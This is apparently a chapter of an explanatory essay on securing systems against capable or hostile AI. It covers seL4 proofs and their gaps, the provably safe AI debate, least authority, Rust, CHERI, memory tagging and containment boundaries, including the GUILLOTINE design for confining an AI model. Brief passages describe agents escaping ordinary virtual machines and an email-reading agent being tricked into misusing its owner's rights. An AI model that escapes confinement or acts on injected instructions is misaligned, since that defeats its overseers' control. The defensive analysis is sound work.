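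Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and it may still have had exploitable bugs. The engineers expected some in the camera's Linux system, so they isolated it. The network component was ordinary C code, and they relied on encryption to make a break-in there harmless. They wrote the communication, encryption and mission programs in a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. They also had no formal proof for the system as a whole. They argued informally, from the proofs about the kernel, that only authorised commands could reach the flight computer.

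As Anderson pointed out, a failed break-in is weak evidence by itself. The flight is better evidence because the isolation had also been proved and the attackers were well placed to find an assumption that the engineers had missed. However, the comparison with 2013 doesn't isolate the effect of the proof. The engineers had also divided the software into parts, changed programming languages and cut the number of connections, so the helicopter might have survived the same attack with a well-built but unproved kernel. The proof makes a difference against an attacker who can find flaws in the kernel itself. Heiser also reports that DARPA invited visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to "steal this drone", and nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

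### Assumptions and gaps

Klein and colleagues wrote that their verification was "not an absolute guarantee". Anyone who wanted to attack the proved properties, they added, would have to look at the assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets these out:

- Hardware: the chip works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware.
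- Caches: the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold temporary copies of data and of the tables that translate memory addresses.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines of code start the kernel in the right state.
- Device access: no device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- The kernel's own view of memory: the researchers identified every condition under which the kernel's memory behaves normally. Isabelle checks the conditions they listed but can't tell whether the list is complete.
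- The proof itself: Isabelle has checked it correctly, and the logic underneath is consistent.

The last of these is probably the safest. Isabelle's checking core is small, and Klein and colleagues estimated that an independent checker would take a few hundred lines.

A more practical worry is that many devices, including network cards, can read and write memory directly without going through the processor, so the kernel's usual checks don't apply to them. A faulty or malicious driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel. Processors often include a filter, called an IOMMU, that limits which memory each device can reach. But none of the verified configurations accounts for it, so an owner has to verify these devices' drivers or rely on code and hardware outside the proof.

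The proofs cover timing only partly. Trustworthy Systems verified upper limits on how long the kernel's operations take on one older Arm processor, which helps owners who need a response by a deadline. But the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are trying to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks. They are also working on a multicore version that would run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which avoids most of the difficulty of reasoning about code that runs in several places at once. They reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the existing multicore design, in which all the cores share one kernel, can add around 50% overhead to critical operations.

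### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software can still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that spread their work over several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, although the researchers looked for bugs there too. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. For example, a proof might assume that data is safely on disk once the program has asked to save it, even though the connecting code never checks that the save succeeded. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools.

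Two more recent errors in seL4 were in unverified configurations, so neither the proof nor the specification had failed. In November 2025, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed an error in how the kernel tracked virtual processors on x86 machines, which a program with certain rights could use to crash the kernel. A year earlier, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in a multicore version for Arm, where the kernel followed an invalid pointer. The proofs rule out that kind of error in the configurations they cover.

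The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, fixed three security flaws, and two of them affected verified configurations.

The first flaw could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, which has the most complete set of proofs. A program with enough rights could request that the kernel clean the cached copy of a piece of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel didn't check whether the memory was still in use, and crashed. Every earlier version had the flaw. Klein and colleagues had written that the kernel would never crash if their assumptions held, and one of those assumptions was that the cache was managed correctly. The two main toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give components the rights needed to cause the crash.

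The second flaw occurred when the kernel switched between guest operating systems on Arm. The kernel failed to save a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, so with careful timing one guest could change a value that another was about to read. This was a small breach of integrity, and it affected 64-bit Arm even though engineers had proved integrity there. The proof had again relied on a false assumption, this time that the code for switching between programs was correct.

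The most serious flaw was on x86, in an unverified configuration that runs virtual machines. A malicious guest, working with the program that manages it, could make the kernel jump to an address the attacker chose and run any code there in unrestricted mode. A kernel that satisfies its specification should not allow this, but nobody had proved that this configuration did satisfy it. The flaw was in versions 13 to 15, so somebody who chose seL4 for its proofs and used it as a hypervisor on an x86 server could have been exposed for up to two years.

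The seL4 Foundation hasn't traced any of these flaws to a false theorem. New proofs continue to uncover bugs, including some that the July release fixed in the mixed-criticality version. Later in 2026, the Foundation released seL4 17.0.0 after auditing the code that its proofs don't cover, both in unverified configurations and in the unproved parts of verified ones. The audit found more security problems, a number of which Anthropic had reported.

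## The argument that only proof is enough

The proofs about seL4 cover one small kernel and took years of work. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro call for proofs about almost everything that a hostile AI could use to cause a catastrophe, including nuclear weapons, biological laboratories, drones and the chips that run AI models. They call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in the paper's subtitle, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

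Their argument has five premises:

1. A capable enough adversary will find and use any flaw that exists.
2. If no proof of safety exists, some way to violate safety does.
3. A small program can check a proof cheaply and reliably, whoever wrote the proof.
4. People can specify the properties that matter.
5. Engineers can model hardware well enough for proofs about the model to hold for the real machine.

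If the first two are true, such an adversary will eventually defeat any system that has no safety proof. The other three make proof a practical alternative. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not that the proof would be good enough to persuade a judge.

### One order through a DNA synthesiser

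The proposal has four building blocks:

- Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest properties, such as never treating a number as a memory address. The computer that receives the program checks the proof before running it.
- A provable contract is a rule built into secure hardware, which checks that an action complies with a specification before the action happens.
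- Provably compliant hardware is a device that such a contract governs. A compliant AI chip, for example, would run only proof-carrying code that met the chip's specification.
- A provable meta-contract limits how people may create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a particular voting procedure.

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules to match a given sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to refuse to run without a proof of safety. They don't give a detailed design, but the safety rule might be that the machine must never make any of 1,000 banned sequences, each 50 letters long.

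1. A health authority puts the banned list into the machine's contract. A meta-contract accepts changes to the list only if five of seven named organisations sign them.
2. A laboratory wants a large batch of variants of a harmless 50-letter sequence. Its AI system writes a control program that fixes 10 of the letters and lets the other 40 vary. The program could produce 4^40 different sequences, about 10^24, which is far too many to compare with the list one at a time.
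3. The AI system attaches a proof. For each banned sequence, the proof names a fixed letter that differs. In banned sequence 212, say, the seventh letter is G, but the program always makes it A. A thousand such comparisons cover every variant.
4. A chip in the synthesiser checks the proof against the exact program that it received. If the proof is valid, the chip unlocks the pumps. Otherwise nothing happens.
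5. If somebody opens the case to get around the chip, sensors make it erase keys that the machine needs in order to work.

The health authority doesn't have to trust the laboratory or its AI system, because a false proof would fail the check.

### When no proof exists

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a safety property without a proof must have a violation. A set of axioms usually fits many different mathematical structures. The theorem is that a statement true in every structure that fits the axioms can be proved from them, so a statement with no proof must be false in at least one of these structures. Tegmark and Omohundro also base their conclusion on the point that even the largest computer has only finitely many states.

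The argument is right for a finite machine with a complete description, because a simple search of the states the machine can reach ends with either a proof of safety or an attack. Suppose that a biological laboratory has an airlock whose inner and outer doors must never be open together, and the controller opens a door only when the other is closed. Starting with both doors closed, the airlock can reach "inner open" or "outer open", and from either it can only return to "both closed". It can reach no other state, so the list of these three states is a proof of safety. Now suppose that a maintenance command can open the outer door at any time. The search then finds that opening the inner door and sending the command leaves both doors open, which is an attack.

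But the search may be impossibly long. A controller with one kilobyte of memory can have up to 2^8192 states, a number with over 2,400 digits. Much shorter proofs often exist, as they do for seL4, but nobody can count on finding one. If engineers look for a proof and fail, the system's owner doesn't know whether it has a flaw or the proof is just too hard to find.

The theorem also applies only to the description of the machine. If the description of the airlock omits how long a door takes to close, nobody can prove from it that the two doors are never open together, because it fits slow doors as well as fast ones. The airlock might still be safe, if the real doors are fast enough. A false description is more dangerous than an incomplete one. If it says that doors close instantly, engineers can prove that an unsafe airlock is safe. An error of this kind is why the seL4 proofs did not rule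 out the cache flaw.

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, raises the same problem. The website accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligent AI. The page rejects waiting for a proof that such an AI would be good, because people might be wrong about how the real world works.

### Flaws that exist but don't help an attacker

An attacker may be unable to exploit even a real flaw. If a subverter chose the trigger for Dijkstra's sealed adder at random, an attacker who has only the box can't work it out, although one who obtains the design might read it there. The airlock's maintenance command is also a flaw, but if it works only from a switch inside a guarded room, an AI on the internet needs help from someone in that room to use it.

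Cryptography is a more awkward example, because nobody can prove that an outsider will never guess a 128-bit key. A violation exists, as the completeness argument predicts, but engineers can safely ignore it. Cryptographers therefore prove a limit on the attacker's chance of success, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this style of reasoning to hardware, so they presumably wouldn't object to the example. But it means that the safety property has to include what an attacker can compute and how likely an attack is to succeed, as well as whether an attack exists.

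Their wording is also more cautious than the first premise: they write that powerful AI systems "may well" find the violation. Planning for this seems sensible for software that an attacker can read and reach, given what Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, but a flaw won't necessarily lead to a break-in.

### Checking a proof from someone you don't trust

The premise about checking is the strongest of the five. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes a single pass. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. They would let AI systems write programs and proofs but never the checker. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends a similar division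 of labour, in which a person reads the short statement to be proved and a formal system checks the long proof.

The checker and the processor that runs it become part of the trusted computing base. The checker is also part of the attack surface, since anyone can send it a file presented as a proof. It needs protection against malformed files and a limit on file length, or an attacker could keep it running forever. These problems are manageable for a program of a few hundred lines.

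In a detailed 2024 critique of the proposal, Andrew Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a physical machine is the one described in the proof. A hash identifies an exact piece of software, but a synthesiser has no hash, so somebody would have to confirm that its wires and transistors match the design and that nobody has added a backdoor. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines would need intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

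Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested protecting the factory, tracking each part after it leaves, and designing hardware so that sensors can detect dangerous changes. This would help, but buyers would need evidence about the factory and the sensors. The paper lists trustworthy sensors and easy-to-inspect hardware as unsolved research problems.

### Keys and molecules

"No key leaves this chip" is a statement about bits, and an engineer can give it a clear mathematical form. Apart from the signatures the chip is supposed to produce, its outputs must look the same to an outsider whichever key is inside. The engineer still has to decide what counts as an output, and may forget heat or timing.

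"This molecule is safe for humans" is not precise enough to prove. Someone would first have to define harm, choose a dose, and decide whether the claim covers infants, people with rare illnesses, and interactions with every other substance. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper says that a rule against logging in to a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify, but it also describes hypothetical AI systems that would release biochemical designs only if these were "provably safe for humans".

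Dickson's main objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of rules that a proof needs. Omohundro replied that physicists do have such rules for everyday conditions. He said that known theory predicts the result of every experiment at energies below about 10^11 electron volts, away from extreme gravity, and that a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts. Each branch of engineering also has precise models. That may well be true, but knowing the basic equations isn't enough to work out how a virus will affect a patient.

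According to Dickson, predicting that effect precisely would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and velocity v, and the spring has stiffness k, the weight's acceleration a satisfies ma = −kx. Its total energy is

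E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so the weight stays within √(2E/k) of the centre. With k = 100 newtons per metre and E = 2 joules, the limit is 0.2 metres, however long the weight keeps moving.

The spring example also partly answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can collect enough data about the starting state of a complex system. He points out that researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. But we can work out the limit for the spring without its exact starting position or speed, as long as we know that its energy is at most 2 joules.

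Omohundro's method works when somebody can find a simple quantity, like energy, that controls the danger. Nobody knows of one for the health of a human body. The 0.2-metre limit also assumes that nothing pushes the weight. An attacker who nudges the weight in time with its swing adds energy and can drive it past the limit.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proving which DNA is safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, and says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much.

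Some defenders of the proposal reply that it needs to settle only a narrower question, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. The synthesiser with its list of 1,000 sequences is an example. But a list of exact matches would miss an altered sequence with the same effect, and any dangerous sequence that the health authority hasn't thought of. The machine could then follow its contract and still help a terrorist. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post from 2025, explains that proving a program matches its specification doesn't assure us that the specification matches the world.

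*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-authored, addresses this gap by adding an explicit model of the world. A verifier then has to show that an AI system satisfies the safety specification according to that model. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the paper, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

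### Models of real machines

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a mathematical model never matches a machine exactly. They propose measuring the error and including it in the proof. Suppose the pressure in a pipe must stay below 60 units, and a controller starts to close the valve when its sensor reads 55. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 units, and that the pressure rises by at most 2 more while the valve closes, they can prove that the pressure never exceeds 59, even though the sensor is imprecise.

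Dickson doubts that this amounts to a guarantee, arguing that predictions about physical systems are always estimates. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain bugs in the code but didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis, computer and software failures make up about 20% of the risk of losing a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

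Omohundro replied that engineers already use precise models to calculate limits on the probability of failure, and that a proof can at least confirm their calculations. He also accepts that an attacker can make a model's assumptions false. The usual equations for a steel beam assume ordinary steel, and can be wrong if somebody has interfered with its manufacture. Similarly, an attacker who heats the pressure sensor until it reads 6 units too low could push the pressure up to 63. Omohundro therefore wants the model to include everything an attacker might do to violate its assumptions. For the most critical infrastructure, he would like proofs that hold against any attack that the laws of physics allow.

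Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Recent failures suggest that a proof could also fail for a more ordinary reason, without any new physics, if hardware doesn't behave as programmers assume. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in nearby cells flip. Programmers rely on a model in which reading one cell leaves the others unchanged, but real memory chips don't always behave that way.

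Even with perfect knowledge of physics, designers couldn't guarantee every property of a device. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device. Designers can make a chip that loses its key before anyone reads it, but they can't make one that survives every explosion.

A mechanical lock is a small test of whether this kind of modelling works. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could advance the approach, including a lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a lockpicker could learn nothing about the right key from the parts within reach. Readers immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would qualify.

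Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have verified such a lock design and made at least three copies. If somebody did, expert lockpickers who knew the full design would have until the end of 2027 to open one. Goldhaber later put his chances below 10% because no relevant project had started. His estimate is better evidence of how few people have tried than of whether such a lock is possible, but it is a poor sign for a programme that hopes to cover drones and chip factories.

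### The price of demanding proof

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that formal tools can't handle even a small modern AI model, which has a few billion adjustable numbers. One common technique tracks the range in which each value must lie. Omohundro gives a simple example of how it can fail. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but a basic version of the technique treats the two terms as unrelated and reports a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track how values are related, but the computation they need can grow very quickly. In a model with billions of numbers, the reported range could become too wide to rule anything out.

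Omohundro answers that the model itself can stay unverified, as long as it writes an ordinary program for the task and proves that the program is safe. He says an AI system that can't do that "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". One participant in the discussion replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds similarly doubts that programs written by hand or by AI will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

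Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated the objection. They argue that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, owe their advantage to how easily they learn, and that once a network has found a good method, a conventional program could use it just as fast. But extracting the method is difficult. An AI system might have to be at least as intelligent as a person to explain its own knowledge as code, and they admit that this could be too late. They also hope that other AI systems will extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside. But a network that recognises faces or writes essays may not contain any method short enough to verify, and the paper gives no strong reason to expect one.

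Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is that verified tools can't replace other work on AI safety. Even if developers build only a tool that answers questions, somebody can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. The synthesiser's contract would still hold, since the chip checks every order in the same way, whoever or whatever sent it. But the contract covers only the machines that have it. A terrorist with an older synthesiser wouldn't need to defeat the chip, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard.

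In his later comments, Omohundro puts more weight on infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak signals to an attacker's sensors. Much of the argument holds for digital components like these. With methods like those used for seL4, engineers could plausibly prove that the program on the synthesiser's chip unlocks the pumps only for orders that comply with the list, but they have no comparable way to prove that every compliant order is harmless.

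## Limiting what a compromised component can do

Most software will have no proof like seL4's for years, if ever, so engineers also have to plan for attackers who take over part of a system. The principle of least authority gives each part only the access its task needs, which helps keep one failure from spreading. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of security principles includes it as "least privilege". Boeing's engineers applied it when they confined the helicopter's camera software to its own virtual machine.

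### Converting one image

Suppose an engineer at a waterworks receives a photograph of a broken pump. The file is in an unusual format, so the engineer opens it with a small conversion program. The program has an overflow like the one in the 16-byte name, and the sender built the file to exploit it. The sender's code now runs inside the converter.

On a typical desktop computer, a program has all the rights of the person who starts it. The converter only needs to read one file and write another, but the attacker can use it to read every document the engineer can open, copy saved passwords and send them across the internet. If the engineer's account can reach the pump controls, the attacker can change those too.

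Now suppose the converter starts with no access. When the engineer picks the photograph and a name for the new image, the operating system gives the converter one capability token to read the photograph and another to write the new image. The exploit still works, but the attacker can do much less with it. They can ruin the new image, waste processor time, or hide another exploit in the image for whatever program opens it next. To reach the passwords or the pumps directly, they need another flaw, probably in the kernel that enforces the tokens. In the earlier inequality N × p × v > F, least authority lowers v, because the converter alone is worth little, and raises F for an attacker who wants the pumps.

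Tokens also prevent a subtler mistake. Suppose many people share a conversion service that keeps a billing log, and a customer asks it to save a picture under the log file's name. If the service opens files by name, using its own rights, it overwrites the log, even though the customer had no right to touch it. With tokens, the customer must supply one for the output file, and they have none for the log. An AI agent that reads strangers' emails while holding all of its owner's rights can be tricked in the same way.

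Working out what access each part needs is difficult. If engineers give a program too little, it stops working, and the quickest fix is to give it far too much. The problem is especially awkward for AI agents, because the files a request will involve may not be known in advance.

### Memory-safe languages

Least authority limits what an attacker gains from a flaw like the converter's. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented the flaw. Such languages prevent buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using its address after the block has been reused for something else.

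Languages such as Java and Python do this partly by tracking memory while the program runs. This slows the program down, so programmers have traditionally written kernels and firmware in C and C++, where they must do the checking themselves. Rust, a newer language, does much of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects a program that might use the data after its owner has released it. When the compiler can't determine a position in a list beforehand, it adds a check that runs with the program. A Rust program that received the 24-letter name would stop with an error at the seventeenth letter.

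In November 2025, Google's Android team reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). In 2019 their share was above 70%, roughly the norm for the industry. The team had concentrated on writing new code in Rust, and by 2025 Google's engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the system.

The share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety can also fall because other kinds become more common, so the number of memory-safety flaws per line is better evidence. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. The ratio is 5,000, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, and people have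 had longer to search the older code. But even if engineers found 50 more flaws in the same Rust code, it would have only about 10 per million lines.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a program that handles images. It came from "unsafe" Rust, which allows operations that the compiler cannot check, such as accessing hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. The team fixed the flaw before release, and an attacker couldn't have exploited it on devices with Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks with memory that programs cannot access. Switching to Rust does not seem to have slowed the engineers. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

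Over 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were therefore of other kinds, which a memory-safe language does little to prevent. A Rust program can still fail to check a password, give a file to the wrong user, use a predictable key, or treat untrusted text as a command. A pump controller written in any language will accept a pressure limit of 250 unless someone programs it to reject that value. A vast amount of C and C++ code also remains in use, and it needs protection from outside the language until someone rewrites it.

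### Pointers that the processor checks

A pointer is a value that gives the location of something in memory. On most computers it is a 64-bit number, and the processor can't check whether the program should be using it. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, makes each pointer a capability, which is a token that grants access to one stretch of memory. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) describes memory-safe versions of C and C++ built on this design, which let programmers keep most of their existing code.

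According to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), a CHERI pointer has 128 bits for its address, bounds, permissions and type. One further bit, the validity tag, records whether the pointer is genuine. The program that stores a 16-byte name would work like this:

1. The program asks for 16 bytes and receives a pointer to address 1000. Its bounds are 1000 to 1015, its permissions are "read" and "write", and its tag is 1.
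2. Before storing each letter, the processor checks that the tag is 1, that the pointer permits writing and that the address is within bounds. The first 16 letters pass.
3. The seventeenth letter would go to address 1016. The processor blocks the write and hands control to the operating system, which normally ends the program. The neighbouring memory doesn't change.
4. The attacker now tries to forge a pointer by sending 16 bytes in the right format. Ordinary data can't set the tag, so it stays at 0, and the processor blocks any attempt to use those bytes as a pointer.
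5. The program can make a narrower pointer from one it already has, such as a read-only pointer to the first five letters. No instruction lets it make a wider one.

The last rule allows least authority inside a single program. If a web browser gave its image decoder pointers to only one input and one output, the decoder could not reach the rest of the browser's memory. Chisnall's *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* presents such compartments as a lightweight replacement for separate programs that exchange messages through the operating system.

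Use-after-free is harder to prevent, because a pointer to freed memory still has a valid tag. Most CHERI systems remove old pointers before they reuse the memory, so a faulty program may still see the old contents but never somebody else's new data. On CHERIoT, a version for small embedded devices, the hardware blocks every use of an old pointer (CHERIoT, 2025).

CHERI might not have protected the pump controller in the earlier example. The controller stored its four readings next to its pressure limit in the same record, so a fifth reading could still overwrite the limit if one pointer's bounds covered the whole record. Programmers can set tighter bounds for each field, but this breaks some existing C code. An attacker may also only want to crash the controller. A safe stop is better than letting an intruder control the pump, but the waterworks still needs a way to keep the water running.

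Most published performance figures come from Morello, an experimental processor from Arm. CHERI pointers are twice as large as ordinary ones, so the processor's fast memory holds half as many, according to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, which found no notable slowdown when copying data. Programs that use many pointers slow down more. In *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023), Python programs took 1.4 to 2 times as long with CHERI pointers throughout, although they executed only 6.6% to 32% more instructions. According to the paper, the compiler causes a significant part of the delay, and better-tuned processors should reduce it further.

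Commercial CHERI chips are only just arriving. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first CHERIoT chips, made by SCI Semiconductor, a British company that the announcement's author co-founded. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reported that by September the company had orders worth more than £2 million and had raised £5 million to increase production. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chip ships in Chromebooks, plans optional CHERI support in its next design. Cox's *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (2026) reported that Codasip, which licenses processor designs, is selling its low-end business to concentrate on security products that include CHERI. The SCI and OpenTitan chips are for small devices or narrow security tasks, so neither could replace the main processor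 in a phone or a data-centre server.

### Memory tagging

Phones and laptops already use a lower-overhead technique that Arm published in 2019. It gives each 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the pointer. The processor allows an access only if the two tags match. The tags take up about 3% of memory, and pointers stay the same size.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a strengthened form of memory tagging in the iPhone 17 that protects the kernel and more than 70 processes. Neighbouring blocks of memory get different tags, so the processor catches a program that runs off the end of one block into the next. The system changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so old pointers stop working. As with CHERI, an overflow within one block can go undetected.

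There are only 16 possible tags, so if tags are random, a stray pointer to some distant block has a 1 in 16 chance of matching that block's tag. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds, though each failure would crash the program and might alert somebody. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice* therefore calls the technique's main use "probabilistic memory safety". An attacker who learns the tags doesn't have to guess, so Apple put great effort into keeping them secret.

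From 2020 to 2025, Apple's own attack team tried to adapt earlier real-world exploits to the new system but could not rebuild any of them, even with new flaws. In May 2026, however, the security company Calif reported that its researchers had taken full control of a Mac with the protection switched on, starting from an ordinary user account. They did it within a week of finding the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview helped to find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says that getting past Apple's protection also took human expertise. This account is Calif's own, and it withheld the details until Apple could fix the problem.

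Apple had claimed only that the system would make attacks much more expensive. CHERI's bounds check doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or steal, so it can support a stronger claim if the chip works as designed. But CHERI chips are still too rare for an absence of known successful attacks to be strong evidence of their security.

### From containers to one-way links

All these protections work inside a program or between its parts. Owners can also put a whole program, or an AI agent, behind a boundary. Suppose the owner wants a compromised program to have no effect on anything outside except through permitted channels. The trusted computing base for that property depends on the boundary:

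| Boundary | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel that the programs share, and the processor |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the software that imitates disks and network cards, and the processor |
| Virtual machine on a verified hypervisor | The same parts, but with proofs about some of the software |
| Separate computer | The network equipment, and every program elsewhere that accepts its messages |
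| One-way data link | The link's hardware, and the people who make sure there is no other connection |

A container restricts what a group of programs can see and use, but those programs still make requests to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. On Linux, this puts tens of millions of lines of code in the trusted computing base. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Ordinary virtual machines have not reliably contained the most capable AI agents of 2026.

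A separate computer shares no processor or memory with the systems around it, which removes many ways for information to leak. But it still sends them messages, and a flaw in a program that reads those messages could let an attacker through.

A one-way data link can be an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A waterworks can use one to send pressure readings to its office. Even an attacker who controls every computer in the office can't send a command back through the cable, because the office end has no transmitter. However, the office also can't ask for a lost reading again, and engineers need another way to update the software at the waterworks, such as a memory stick, which might itself carry an attack. The link also doesn't keep the readings secret. It is more suitable for a machine that an AI might attack than for the AI itself, because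 a useful AI has to receive questions and send answers.

Confidential virtual machines, which several chip makers sell, use hardware to protect the guest from the hypervisor, but they don't protect the host from a hostile guest. A customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's hypervisor to keep data private. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) point out in *VERISMO* that the guest then needs a new security module to provide services that the hypervisor used to offer, and they built a verified one.

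### A verified layer in Amazon's cloud

The Nitro Isolation Engine, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is a verified boundary in commercial use. AWS announced it in December 2025 and has since made it available on all its servers that use its Graviton5 processor.

AWS has in effect applied least authority to its own hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small Rust program that sits beneath the main AWS hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can change these tables only through the engine, and has no direct access to customers' data. An attacker who took over the rest of the hypervisor would therefore still have to get past the engine to reach that data.

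The team used Isabelle, the same proof program as the seL4 researchers, and proved that:

- The engine follows its specification, always finishes a request, and never commits a memory error.
- Integrity: an operation that changes one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged.
- Confidentiality: if two runs differ only in one guest's private data, nobody else can tell them apart, except through information that the guest is permitted to release.

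The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and AWS (2026) later reported 330,000. The team also used other tools to verify the locks that keep processor cores from interfering with one another, a problem that doesn't arise in the single-core seL4 proofs.

Mulligan wrote that the proof of correctness covers all the engine's operations. In the later *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi writes that the verification covers only requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that AWS plans to extend it. Saidi also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proofs cover only the engine, not the much larger body of software above it. The company says it will let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until they do, customers must rely mainly on AWS's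 own account of what the specification contains.

### Guillotine

A program in an ordinary virtual machine runs on the same processor as the hypervisor and can pick up traces of the hypervisor's work through shared hardware. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes designing the hypervisor and the hardware together so that a hostile AI model shares as little as possible with the software that confines it.

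Their machine has two sets of processor cores. The model's ordinary code runs only on model cores, and the hypervisor runs only on hypervisor cores, which have separate memory. No wires connect the model cores to that memory. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, or switch it off. They also lock the model's program code so the model can't add new code while it runs.

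The model reaches everything else through ports, which are capability tokens for particular devices. To search a database, for example, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The core examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, contacts the database itself and puts the answer in the shared area. A limit on the rate of signals keeps the model from overwhelming the hypervisor. The model must use a port even to reach the graphics processors that do most of its calculations. This could slow the model down, but the paper doesn't measure whether it does or by how much.

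The owners can choose among six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules |
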